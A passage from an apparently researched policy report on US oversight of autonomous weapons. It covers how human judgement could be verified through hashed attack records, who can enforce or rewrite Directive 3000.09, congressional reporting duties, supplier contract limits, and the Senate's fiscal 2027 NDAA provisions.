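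Ten examples cannot represent the 378 uses of AI that officials had counted by February 2026, and not all of them were weapons. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the division's staff shortage, but officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts during the current reorganisation.

### What another state could check

Verifying human judgement is much harder for a foreign government than for a Pentagon auditor. An inspector can see whether an aircraft carries missiles, but the same armed drone might attack either under remote control or autonomously. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, points out that only the software would differ. Armed forces would consider an inspection of that software far too intrusive, and they could load a different version as soon as the inspectors left.

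A ban on all armed drones would be easier to verify, but about 40 countries already have armed uncrewed aircraft, and Altmann thinks they will not give them up soon. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence concluded that arms control for AI-enabled weapons was "currently technically unverifiable", but recommended research into ways to verify it.

*AI Verification*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, assesses inspections more favourably. Inspectors would examine only the parts of a weapon relevant to the rule, such as those that control firing, and check whether AI chips could control them. Anti-tamper techniques would protect the approved code from later changes.

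This would work best for a weapon with a simple, separate firing circuit. A modern drone may use one computer for navigation, recognition and attack, and a small recognition program does not need a special chip. Sealed code would also conflict with the Pentagon's requirement that engineers be able to reprogram an autonomous weapon quickly when it behaves in unintended ways.

### Sealed records of each attack

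Gubrud and Altmann proposed to verify the attack and not the weapon. Each side would keep a detailed record of every attack by an uncrewed weapon and give an international organisation a code that could later reveal tampering. The scheme would work as follows:

1. A recorder at the control station stores what the operator saw, the commands, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and the identities of the operator and commander. Another recorder on the weapon stores events such as the launch of a missile. The state keeps both records.
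2. Software turns each record into a *hash*, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters even one bit of the record. With a common method called SHA-256, the hash has 64 characters whether the record is a sentence or ten hours of video. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
3. A "glass box", whose hardware and software are open to inspection, stores the hash with the time of the command.
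4. The control station sends the code and time to a second glass box on the weapon. This shows that the two were in contact, and the command must have an earlier time than the shot.
5. Inspectors collect the codes regularly.
6. Months later, the organisation chooses an attack, either at random or because it suspects a violation. The state hands over the original record, and the organisation computes the hash again. If the codes match, nobody has changed the record since the attack.

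The delay protects military secrets while they matter most. Altmann suggests it should probably not be much longer than a year. A loitering munition destroys itself and its recorder, so it would send its data to the control station just before impact. He argues that the extra cost would be negligible, because armed forces already record remote-controlled attacks and the necessary software exists.

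The hash proves that a record is unchanged, but a state could have staged the original, for example by filming an operator pressing buttons that had no effect while the weapon chose its own targets. The second recorder and the matching times would make this harder, but Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study ways of cheating. A state could also hide some weapons from the inspectors, and these would have to be discovered through witnesses, wreckage and intelligence. Kallenborn's *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (2025) also proposes checking attacks afterwards, drawing on the methods of drone forensics.

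Records could expose a pretence of human control over large numbers of attacks. If five operators supposedly approved 200 separate attacks in ten minutes, each attack would have had an average of 15 seconds of one person's attention. An investigator could work that out from the approval times alone, then examine what the operators had on their screens. For a single attack, the record would show whether someone had the time and information to exercise judgement, but not what that person was thinking.

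The United States could use sealed records without a treaty. If the Pentagon's inspector general held a copy of the codes, it would be harder for a unit to alter its account of a disputed strike. A Senate draft would require weapons to keep data on how they select targets, but ordinary logs lack this protection against tampering.

### A declaration without inspectors

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, the main international text that the United States has promoted in this area, has no means of verification. The United States launched it in February 2023, and more than 50 countries have endorsed it. These countries pledge to test military AI rigorously, train its users, conduct legal reviews and keep the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. They do not have to admit inspectors, submit regular reports or answer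 complaints from one another.

The declaration is a non-binding list of good practices, which is one reason so many governments could accept it quickly. An inspector can check a missile stockpile against an agreed limit, but the declaration sets no limit on weapons and leaves each state to decide what counts as adequate testing or care. Evidence of compliance would mostly be secret test results, which few governments would show to a rival.

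A rule can work without inspectors. Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect the bans on blinding lasers and on bullets that expand in the body, although neither ban has compliance measures. Doctors can recognise the injuries those weapons cause, but the wreckage from an autonomous attack may look the same as wreckage from an attack that a person ordered.

Altmann suggests that states could start using sealed records voluntarily, before any treaty. Each government would deposit its codes with a trusted intermediary and decide later whether to release a recording. A government could then answer a false accusation by releasing the recording, but one with something to hide could withhold it.

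## Who can enforce, waive or rewrite the rules

Most of the people who could enforce Directive 3000.09 work for the Department of Defense, whose leaders can also waive or replace it. Congress and the courts are independent of the department, but Congress has so far mainly demanded information, and judges rarely hear complaints about how the military fights.

### The chain of command and military law

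Commanders have the most direct means of enforcement. They can stop a unit from using a weapon, remove an officer from a post or send a case to a court-martial (a military criminal trial). Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the armed forces, makes it an offence to violate a general regulation, disobey a lawful order or neglect a duty.

Violating Directive 3000.09 is not automatically an offence. Military courts generally convict people of violating a regulation only if it governs individual conduct and makes clear that violators face punishment. Most of the directive instead assigns tasks to officials. A prosecutor would usually need to prove that someone disobeyed a commander's order implementing the directive or neglected a duty.

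Suppose officials approved a loitering munition only for attacks in which an operator confirms each target. If a brigade commander ordered crews to keep it in that mode, but a sergeant switched it to automatic and it hit a bus, the sergeant would have disobeyed an order. If the commander had never passed on the restriction, the case against the sergeant would be weak, and the commander might have neglected a duty. If everyone had followed the procedures and the software had misclassified the bus as an army lorry, probably nobody would have committed a crime.

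Human Rights Watch and others warn of an "accountability gap" when a machine kills unlawfully and no person is criminally responsible. Commanders can be guilty of failing to stop their subordinates' crimes, but this doctrine does not cover a software mistake because a machine cannot commit a crime. The gap does not extend to every unlawful killing by a machine, since a commander who sent an autonomous munition into a busy town without considering the traffic could still have neglected a duty.

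Prosecutions are rare even when people make all the decisions. In October 2015 the crew of a US gunship mistook a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for another building and attacked it, killing 42 people. The military disciplined 16 service members, with measures such as reprimands and suspensions. It charged none with a crime, because investigators concluded that those involved had not known they were attacking a hospital.

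The president, at the top of this chain, can pardon offenders. In 2019 Trump pardoned two Army officers over killings in Afghanistan, one of whom was still awaiting trial. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025. The law bars defence officials from interfering with these lawyers' independent advice, but it did not prevent Hegseth from replacing them.

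Military law applies to the nuclear rule in much the same way. An officer who forwarded a computer's missile warning without a required check could be punished for breaking the warning centre's procedures, but not for contradicting a published policy statement.

### Inspectors and auditors

The Pentagon's inspector general can demand documents, examine classified programmes and investigate complaints from staff, whom the law protects from reprisals. The office makes recommendations and tells Congress whether managers have followed them, but it cannot order anyone to change a weapon or cancel a project.

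The inspector general examined how the Pentagon's AI office governs and buys AI in *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025). When the report came out, one recommendation was "closed", meaning inspectors had verified the correction, and another was only "resolved", meaning managers had agreed to it or proposed a remedy.

An inspector general could strengthen enforcement of Directive 3000.09 by checking weapons that the services exempted from senior review. Inspectors could compare the written reason for each exemption with what the software can do and how troops use it. No published audit appears to have done this.

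The defence department's inspector general is less independent than a court. The defence secretary can stop an investigation that involves operational plans or intelligence if national security requires it, but the inspector general must then tell Congress within 30 days. The president can also dismiss the inspector general, as Trump did in January 2025, along with more than a dozen counterparts at other agencies.

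GAO works for Congress, so the defence secretary cannot dismiss its auditors, but GAO cannot compel the Pentagon to act. In its October 2026 audit, GAO suggested that Congress consider directing the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations on AI.

Four of the ten officials whom GAO surveyed for that audit said their projects' requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). This did not necessarily break a rule, because the principles came from a memo and were "not a department instruction", as Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR. A directive is binding, so a similar finding about Directive 3000.09 would be more serious, but an auditor would still have to persuade the Pentagon or Congress to act on it. As of 22 October, the Pentagon had not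 made the changes it had agreed to in response to the audit.

### Reports of possible war crimes

A separate Pentagon directive on the law of war requires troops, civilian staff and contractors to report incidents that may have violated that law. A commander who has credible information about such an incident must report it up the chain of command and have it investigated. Neither duty requires proof that a violation occurred.

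This system detects possible crimes, not breaches of Directive 3000.09. If an autonomous drone left its approved area and crashed in an empty field, it would have failed one of the directive's main requirements, but there would be no possible war crime to report. Even civilian deaths might not trigger a report if the commander regarded them as accidental.

Enforcement also depends on somebody finding a strike suspicious. If software recommends the wrong target and the missile hits it, the operators may think the strike succeeded, and the error may emerge only when journalists or relatives identify the dead. The Senate's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS, whether or not anyone suspects a crime.

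### Why outsiders can rarely sue

A person who sues the government in federal court must have "standing", meaning a concrete injury that the court could remedy. A campaigner who objects to the Pentagon's approval of a weapon has no such injury, and neither does a taxpayer who helped pay for it.

Relatives of the children who died in Minab have an obvious injury, but other rules limit their ability to sue. The government can be liable for damages only if it has consented to such claims. The Federal Tort Claims Act gives that consent for many kinds of negligence, but excludes claims arising from wartime combat or from injuries in foreign countries.

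Judges are also reluctant to review decisions about whom to attack. In 1998 US missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that the government linked to chemical weapons and Osama bin Laden. The owners sued, but in 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington held that the decision to attack was a political question for the president and Congress. In 2017 the same court dismissed a suit by relatives of two Yemeni men killed in a drone strike. Judge Janice Rogers Brown called congressional oversight "a joke" but agreed that precedent required the dismissal.

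Under a 1950 Supreme Court ruling, American soldiers cannot sue the government for injuries that arise from their service. Their families could try to sue the manufacturer of a faulty weapon, but a contractor often has a defence if it built what the government specified and warned of the dangers it knew about.

The directive does not help any of these people, because it is an internal order that gives outsiders no rights. Courts can still hear a few narrower disputes. If a manufacturer faked test results to sell an autonomous weapon, an employee who knew could sue on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act and receive part of any money recovered. A journalist could sue under the Freedom of Information Act for a report on autonomous weapons, although the Pentagon could withhold the classified parts.

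### The reports that Congress receives

Three statutes require the Pentagon to inform the congressional defence committees, which are the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers.

| Provision | Deadline | Contents | Form | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 251, fiscal 2024 | 30 days after a change to the directive | What changed and why | Briefing | None |
| Section 1066, fiscal 2025 | 31 December each year, from 2025 | Lethal autonomous weapons approved, waived, under review or not approved | Unclassified report, with an optional classified annex | 31 December 2029 |
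| Section 1061, fiscal 2026 | 30 days after a waiver | Reason, weapon or technology, expected duration | Unclassified written notice, with an optional classified annex | None |

None of the three requires publication, though the committees could release an unclassified document without exposing official secrets. No copy of the first yearly report, which was due at the end of 2025, appears to be public. The second is due on 31 December 2026.

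*FY2024 NDAA, Section 251* (2023) requires a briefing on each change to Directive 3000.09, but only after the Pentagon has made the change. A briefing can be oral, so it might leave no document that a later Congress or a journalist could obtain. The section also refers only to that directive, while the two later provisions add "or any successor". If the Pentagon cancelled the directive and issued a new one under another number, it would have to explain the cancellation but could argue that Section 251 did not cover later changes to the replacement.

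The yearly report is the most informative of the three because it must list weapons that officials did not approve. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066* also requires dates for approvals and waivers. The first report had to cover "all relevant time periods", so it could show whether any weapon had gone through senior review since 2012. Each later report covers only the time since the previous one.

But the lists have large gaps. Section 1066 does not define a lethal autonomous weapon, so the Pentagon decides which weapons count. A ship's defensive gun that is exempt from review would not appear on any of the lists, even if it had fired on an airliner. Although the section's title mentions deployment, the Pentagon does not have to say where it has sent these weapons, how many it has, what they have attacked, or why officials approved or refused a particular weapon.

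*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* requires that the committees be notified of individual waivers, so they no longer have to wait for the yearly report. Less than two weeks before the first yearly report was due, the section also added a requirement that it list any lethal autonomous weapon that is undergoing a legal review, has failed one or has received a waiver from one. Listing waivers of legal review is a useful precaution, since the directive's waiver covers only senior review. But Congress did not require the Pentagon to include the lawyers' opinions, and it left the list of approved weapons unchanged.

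Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that Section 1061 does not require officials to update Congress when they extend a waiver beyond its expected duration. Suppose the deputy secretary waived review of a drone for six months in March 2027 and then extended the waiver for two years. The committees would learn of the original waiver in April and see the drone in that year's report, but the 2028 report might omit it because the waiver dated from an earlier period. One could argue that an extension is a new waiver and needs a new notice, but the statute does not settle this. Basumallik and colleagues suggest requiring an update for each extension and regular updates for waivers with no end date.

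The fiscal 2026 act imposes other duties that could reveal more. A committee under the deputy secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs must send Congress a strategy for advanced AI by 31 January 2027, including ways to preserve appropriate human decision-making. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by the end of June 2026 that the committee existed, although it was due by 1 April. By January 2028, the Pentagon must also assess AI systems that have at least 500 users a year. These assessments could cover widely used targeting software that Directive 3000.09 leaves out, but the Pentagon will choose the standards.

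### What Congress can do with the information

Congress can refuse to pay for a weapon, a stronger power than any it has used under the directive. It can also withhold some money until the Pentagon provides something lawmakers want. In the fiscal 2026 act, lawmakers held back a quarter of the travel budget of Hegseth's office until the department gave them unedited video of its strikes on suspected drug boats. They could do the same to obtain a late report on autonomous weapons.

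Any bill to change these rules needs a majority in both chambers of Congress and the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto. Committees can hold hearings and issue subpoenas, but the majority party usually decides whether they do. Minority members can send letters to officials, but the officials may ignore them.

A single senator can still apply pressure by delaying the Senate's approval of nominees. In 2023 Senator Tommy Tuberville, a Republican, held up more than 400 military promotions for months over the Pentagon's policy on travel for abortions. He did not get the policy changed, and the delays affected officers who had nothing to do with it.

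### Rewriting the directive

The Pentagon can change the directive without public comment because the law requiring agencies to consult on new rules exempts military matters. It has not done so often. In 2023 Michael Horowitz told reporters that the department must reissue, update or cancel each directive every ten years, and that this deadline had prompted that year's revision, according to Breaking Defense.

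President Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 ordered a faster schedule, with an update due by 3 September 2026 and a review every year after that. No update had appeared by early December. It is most likely late, since the Pentagon published both earlier versions, but the Pentagon could also have issued a new text without publishing it. In that case it would have had to brief the defence committees within 30 days, so some members of Congress may know more than the public.

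NSPM-11 sets no penalty for missing the deadline, and only the president could insist on compliance. The 2023 directive remains in force until the Pentagon replaces it.

The administration's main reason for changing AI policy is speed. In NSPM-11, the White House blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that had slowed the adoption of AI, and argued that competitors were using autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. It told agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Hegseth had already told the department, in his AI strategy of 9 January, to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite behave as intended.

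However, NSPM-11 does not order the Pentagon to abolish senior review or weaken the human role. The new directive must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, which the memorandum defines as a succession of individuals. That definition could support a rule that software may never take a commander's place. But the memorandum does not mention "appropriate levels of human judgment", so the new directive could drop that phrase and still comply.

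An update to the directive could also reduce what the Pentagon must report to Congress. Section 1066 requires lists of weapons that officials have approved, waived or refused under the directive or its successor. If a new directive exempted most autonomous weapons from review, the reports could be accurate but list almost none of them. Lawmakers would learn of the change from the briefing under Section 251, but only after it had taken effect.

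Senator Gallego tried to get answers before then. In his letter of 12 June, Gallego gave Hegseth two weeks to explain:

- how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including attacks based on software's recommendations
- whether the Pentagon had assessed adversaries' interest in using autonomous weapons incidents to weaken US access to allied territory
- how it would balance rapid adoption against the risk of enemy manipulation
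- what would protect civilians in countries that host US forces
- whether and how often it briefed allies about autonomous weapons on or crossing their territory
- which staff were responsible for reducing civilian harm from these weapons and from targeting software

The first and last questions go beyond the current directive, which does not cover most software that recommends targets. About a week later, Gallego told NOTUS that he had not received a reply, and none appears to be public. He feared that taking people out of decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war.

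Horowitz was less worried about the update. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. That trust is easier to justify for faults that endanger US troops than for errors that harm only foreign civilians. The cuts to the Pentagon's testing office have made both harder to find.

Republican Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy on this technology could be out of date in six months, which is an argument for frequent reviews. But weapons take years to build, and a munition that entered formal development in 2026 and reached troops in 2030 could pass through four yearly reviews of the rules. If the standard changed each time, engineers would have trouble designing for it, and officials could lower it to fit weapons that were nearly finished.

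### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth's plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command raises the question of whether the organisation that buys autonomous weapons could also take over approving them. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). Combatant commands usually direct operations and rely on the armed services for most of their weapons, but Hegseth wants this one to have "service-like authorities" so it could develop and buy its own.

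US Special Operations Command already has such powers by law, but its commander must still submit autonomous weapons for senior review. The same arrangement could apply to the new command.

Hegseth may not wait for Congress to grant the powers. Under the planning memo of 30 November, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if legislation does not come, Vincent reports. Drones bought under delegated powers would still need review. But Hegseth could also amend the directive to let the new commander approve the command's own weapons, and would only have to brief Congress afterwards. Nothing public suggests that he plans this. The Pentagon intends to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and senators could ask about it before voting on a nominee.

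The department is already trying to shorten other approvals. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November Hegseth issued guidance to reform the lengthy process for buying and fielding weapons that shoot down drones. This does not necessarily weaken Directive 3000.09, because supervised weapons that defend bases against drones are already mostly exempt from senior review. The effect would be greater if the Pentagon applied the same approach to autonomous weapons that search for targets.

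### Limits in suppliers' contracts

A company can write limits on the use of its product into the contract. In his January strategy, Hegseth sought to end this practice for AI. He called for models "free from usage policy constraints" that may limit lawful military applications, and told officials to put the words "any lawful use" into AI contracts within 180 days.

The military was already using Anthropic's Claude models on classified networks when the company refused to drop its bans on using them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for companies that might let an adversary sabotage US systems.

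Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case. Neither interim ruling decided whether a supplier should be able to limit how the military fights. Anthropic had standing to sue because it had lost business, an injury that a campaigner against autonomous weapons would not have.

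The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the law should set limits on military force, rather than a private company like Anthropic. A commander cannot rely on a supplier that might object during an operation. Anthropic answered that it knew its models' weaknesses and that they were not yet reliable enough to choose and kill targets without human oversight. It offered to help make them more reliable. It could also point out that the government was free to buy from another supplier.

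The Pentagon's argument would be stronger if the law contained a limit. The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in April that the directive's requirement for human judgement does not mean that a weapon must have a human in the loop. "Any lawful use" can therefore include a fully autonomous weapon that officials have approved. A company's limit, however, covers only its own product, and the company can drop it at any time.

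Other suppliers accepted broader terms. Elon Musk's xAI reportedly agreed to all lawful uses on classified systems. OpenAI also accepted lawful use, but published a clause that bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires human judgement rather than human control, so this clause may prohibit very little. OpenAI said its contract held the Pentagon to that directive even if the policy later changed. Such a term would protect the testing rules better than the directive itself does. Google's agreement reportedly included a statement that its AI should not be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave the company no veto over lawful operations.

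NSPM-11 made it harder for suppliers to resist government demands. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system that troops depend on, and must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, as far as the law allows. They can make exceptions of up to a year.

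## What the bills before Congress would change

The Senate Armed Services Committee put several limits on AI and autonomous weapons into its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027. The bill had not become law by early December 2026. If the limits became law, only Congress could repeal them, whereas the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive and a supplier can drop the limits in its contracts.

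### Where the 2027 defence bill stands

The House and Senate armed services committees approved their drafts in June. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), the House committee voted 44 to 12 for its bill, H.R. 8800, and the Senate committee voted 18 to 9 for what became S. 4784.

On 30 June the House voted 224 to 198 against the terms for debating its bill. Two weeks later the Senate voted 50 to 46 to take up its own bill, but the motion needed 60 votes (Zengerle, 2026, *US Senate Democrats block $1.15 trillion defense bill over Iran war objections*). Democrats were protesting against the Iran war, not the AI provisions.

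The House narrowly passed its version on 22 July. It had already decided to attach the SAVE America Act, which would tighten identity checks for voters, before sending the combined bill to the Senate. Lee reported that Senate Republican leaders lacked the votes for the act, and that Trump had said he would sign no other legislation until the act reached him. The dispute over voting rules could therefore delay the weapons provisions.

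The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page lists no compromise text, and there is no public report of one. The last three defence acts all became law in December, so this is not unusually late. Any bill that has not passed both chambers in the same form will lapse when a new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Negotiators could also change or drop the Senate provisions, as they did with the House's nuclear section in 2024.

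### What the Senate committee's draft would add

Most of the provisions are in Section 1647 of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). They largely follow a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The Arms Control Association reports that the committee's Republican majority accepted the provisions.

| Provision | Operative words | Compared with current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear prohibition | No use of autonomy or AI "for the decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" | Adds a binding ban; current law has only a statement of policy |
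| Human judgement | Personnel must "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" and "consistently monitor" AI-enabled autonomous weapons | Codifies the first duty, adds the second |
| Responsibility | Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" | Adds a new phrase |
| Intervention | Operators must keep "a means for human intervention to disengage or deactivate" misbehaving systems | Tightens an AI principle that an automatic safeguard could satisfy |
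| Fail-safes | Mechanisms "to enable manual control" of a jammed or deceived weapon | Adds |
| Records | "target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions" | Adds |
| Testing | Weapons must work as expected "against adaptive adversaries" | Mostly codifies, but puts the testing director in charge |
| Incident repository | A central store of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | Adds |

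The testing duties would apply "regardless of the acquisition pathway", so they would cover fast-track programmes not on the testing office's oversight list. That office had only 45 civilian posts in January, and the draft would give it much more work. The draft also lets the director appoint a designee. If the designee came from the service that wanted the weapon, the service would again be judging its own work.

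The repository would cover malfunctions that harm nobody, which the rules on reporting possible war crimes do not cover. It would also cover cases in which a weapon selected a target against its commander's intent but nobody fired.

The committee wants the Pentagon to imitate aviation safety reporting. American pilots can report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator generally does not use the reports to punish them. Similar protection could encourage weapon operators to report errors. The draft requires the Pentagon to share lessons internally but does not require it to publish them.

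### Whether the ban reaches AI that shapes a launch decision

The nuclear ban probably does not cover AI that influences a launch decision. Software could report an attack, rank the president's options and recommend a strike, and the president would still make the decision.

The words "for the decision" could be read more broadly, because advising a president is arguably a use of AI *for* a decision. A drafter who only wanted to stop machines from deciding could have written "to make the decision". But the broader reading would cast doubt on AI in early warning, which Congress endorsed in Section 1638 two years earlier. The committee also left out Senator Gillibrand's ban on AI in nuclear targeting.

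The ban covers "autonomy" as well as AI. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) defines autonomy to include making an action automatic. Under that definition, the ban would cover even a simple timer that fired missiles unless somebody reset it. The bill mentions only launch, but the committee added "detonation", which matters for bombs because aircraft drop them rather than launch them.

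The ban is narrower than declared policy in other ways. It does not cover a decision to stop using nuclear weapons, or the steps that carry out a president's order, such as authentication and transmission. It binds the Secretary of Defense but not the president or the Department of Energy. It forbids only the use of an automatic launch system, so the Pentagon could arguably build one as long as it never relied on it. The 2023 bill would instead have cut off funding.

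### Whether "appropriate levels" becomes enforceable

The draft forbids lethal force by an autonomous weapon "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". This would turn the directive's main standard into a legal limit on the secretary. The draft also seems to supply the definition that the directive lacks, by setting out two levels:

- Level 1: if the weapon failed, it would pose "little to no risk to human life or safety".
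- Level 2: if the weapon failed, the risk would be "moderate to high".

The two levels are based on danger rather than the degree of human judgement, and Section 1647 does not specify what a person must do at either one. The main practical difference is that the full list of testing duties applies only at Level 2.

Nearly every lethal weapon would be at Level 2, whether an operator had to confirm each target or a commander set only an area and a time limit. Manufacturers of either kind of weapon could still claim to have met the standard.

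AI software would have its own two levels, based on its data and mission. A program that used protected medical records would automatically be at Level 2. Targeting software would be at Level 2 only if it used protected personal data or if its failure would "severely affect" the Pentagon's ability to carry out the software's mission, and neither criterion mentions civilian deaths.

The phrase "ultimate human responsibility" adds little precision, because a person can be responsible for something they did not control at the time. A ship's captain, for example, can be responsible for a collision that happened while the captain was asleep. Section 1653 of the draft separately deals with human oversight of the use of force, so the question of human control would not depend on Section 1647 alone.

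Putting the phrase into statute would make the standard harder to repeal, though it would remain almost as hard to apply. The Pentagon could not drop it in the update that Trump ordered, and auditors could cite a law instead of an internal order. But the Coons-Reed bill creates no penalties and no right to sue, so relatives of someone killed by an autonomous weapon would face the same obstacles in court as now.

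### Duties to supervise and intervene

Parts of the draft are much stricter than the directive. The directive allows a loitering munition with no radio link after launch if it passes senior review. That weapon would seem to break two of the draft's general duties, because nobody could monitor it or switch it off.

Another part of the same section weakens those duties by requiring supervision, a way to stop an attack and manual control only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could leave out the radio link and then argue that a way to stop the weapon was not appropriate for that design. Pentagon lawyers would probably rely on this part, since courts often let a specific provision prevail over a general one.

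Manual control is also an odd remedy for jamming, because jamming cuts the link a person would need to take control. A more realistic fail-safe would make the weapon break off its attack. The duty to keep records is firmer because it does not depend on the weapon's design, and most weapons could store some data or send it before impact.

### A wider review with fewer approvers

The draft would change the existing review process considerably, making it stricter in some ways and looser in others, although the Arms Control Association describes the draft as codifying that process.

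The review would start before prototyping, while the directive requires approval only before formal development. Each approval would expire after three years, and weapons that the Pentagon had approved or exempted under the directive would need new approval. The review would also be broader, covering any "artificial intelligence capability". If it applied to all 378 uses of AI that officials had counted by February 2026, renewals alone would average 126 a year. The real number would be smaller, because similar variants could share an approval and some uses would be exempt.

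But where the directive requires three approvals at each stage, the draft would give both decisions to one official, either the under secretary in charge of research or anyone else the defence secretary designated. That official would only have to consult the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and the Under Secretary for Policy would have no required role. Under this wording, Defense Secretary Hegseth could designate the head of his planned Autonomous Warfare Command. The statute would set a minimum, so the Pentagon could keep all three approvals, but dropping two of them would no longer weaken a rule that Congress wanted.

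It is unclear whether targeting software such as Maven would need review. The draft exempts "Autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", which could describe Maven. However, it lists its exemptions as "categories of autonomous weapon systems", so they arguably cannot cover software that is not a weapon. The second reading is better, because the first would give the words "artificial intelligence capability" little effect. If the second reading prevailed, the draft would close the directive's largest gap. Congress could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that says whether such software needs review.

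### What would remain exempt

The draft's exemptions resemble the directive's but remove more requirements. The directive exempts a ship's defensive gun from senior review but still requires it to allow appropriate human judgement and undergo testing. The draft would also exempt the gun from the general duties and the new testing duties. The ban on lethal force without appropriate judgement would still apply to the gun, but the two levels meant to explain "appropriate judgement" would not.

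The committee also widened the exemption for supervised weapons used against sudden or overwhelming attacks. The directive exempts them only if they are defending a base or a crewed platform, but the draft does not limit what they defend. However, the draft covers more cyber capabilities, excluding only those "reasonably judged to be non-lethal in nature", while the directive excludes them all.

A new exemption would cover missiles that home in on a target a person has "individually designated", as long as the missile does not have to choose between possible targets. This wording is clearer than the directive's "specific target group". A swarm searching for a scattered formation of tanks would not qualify.

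The committee removed a much larger exemption from the Coons-Reed bill. The exemption would have covered weapons that nobody continuously monitored, if the secretary found them safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no defence committee objected within 30 days. The Supreme Court held in 1983 that Congress cannot overrule an executive decision without passing a law, so courts might have struck down the committees' right to object.

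The committee's review rules also omit a waiver in Coons and Reed's original bill, which would let an under secretary "temporarily waive" an updated legal review "for longer than one year" during a conflict or for a compelling national interest. They probably meant "no longer than one year". Their bill does not include the directive's waiver for urgent military need, so the Pentagon could not use that waiver to skip the reviews the bill requires.

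### The other bills

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, has proposed three outright prohibitions. The table compares her bill, as her office's *AI Guardrails Act* summary describes it, with the Coons-Reed bill and the committee's draft.

| Subject | Coons-Reed | Senate committee, Section 1647 | Slotkin (summary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch | No AI or autonomy for "the decision to initiate the launch" | The same, plus "detonation" | No AI for launch or detonation |
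| Nuclear targeting | No ban | No ban | Not mentioned |
| Lethal force | None "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment" | The same | No autonomous lethal weapons without human involvement |
| Waivers and exceptions | Ten exemptions, one for unmonitored weapons; legal-review waiver | Ten exemptions, none for unmonitored weapons | Not mentioned |
| Reporting | Yearly until 2037 | Yearly until 2037, plus the repository | Not mentioned |
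| Penalties | None | None attached to the prohibitions | Not mentioned |

Slotkin's rule on lethal force may be less strict than it sounds. Her office says the aim is for humans to set the limits within which AI and autonomous weapons use force. A commander who restricted a munition to a set area and time could argue that this counted as human involvement, even if nobody approved the target.

The Arms Control Association describes three other proposals from the same period. One, introduced by Kirsten Gillibrand on 2 June, would ban AI in nuclear targeting. This ban would come closer than any other proposal to addressing the main weakness of the nuclear rule, which is that software can narrow a president's choices without making the decision. It could be hard to apply because planners already use software to match warheads to targets, so Congress would have to distinguish AI from ordinary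 calculation.

The committee took substantial parts of its text from another bill, written by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Those parts probably include the incident repository and the duties on intervention and records, since the Coons-Reed bill has no repository and no such list of design features. Senator Adam Schiff introduced a separate proposal. The committee's text is less specific about domestic surveillance than the Democratic senators' other bills. It lets the military monitor people in the United States in line with "applicable provisions of law", while the Coons-Reed bill also requires a warrant.

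### The case for a statute and the case against

The best argument for a statute is that it is harder to undo than an administration's policy. The Biden administration's prohibition on removing humans from the nuclear loop lasted 20 months, and Trump ended it with one sentence that did not mention the prohibition. In contrast, when the Bush administration wanted to lift a 1993 statutory ban on research that could lead to a new low-yield nuclear weapon, it had to persuade Congress, which lifted the ban in 2003.

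Senator Slotkin's office argues that Congress must set limits on AI in high-stakes decisions, and that some command decisions are too consequential to leave to machines, however well they perform. It still wants the Pentagon to adopt AI "at speed and at scale". The committee similarly urges the Pentagon in its draft to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, so even the draft's supporters are not proposing to keep autonomous weapons out of the military.

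A statute would also help oversight, because the existing yearly report on lethal autonomous weapons ends in 2029 and the new one would continue until 2037. However, the draft requires only a report on "the administration of this section" and does not list its contents. The existing law requires lists of the weapons that officials approved, waived or refused, so Congress would lose information if it let that report expire.

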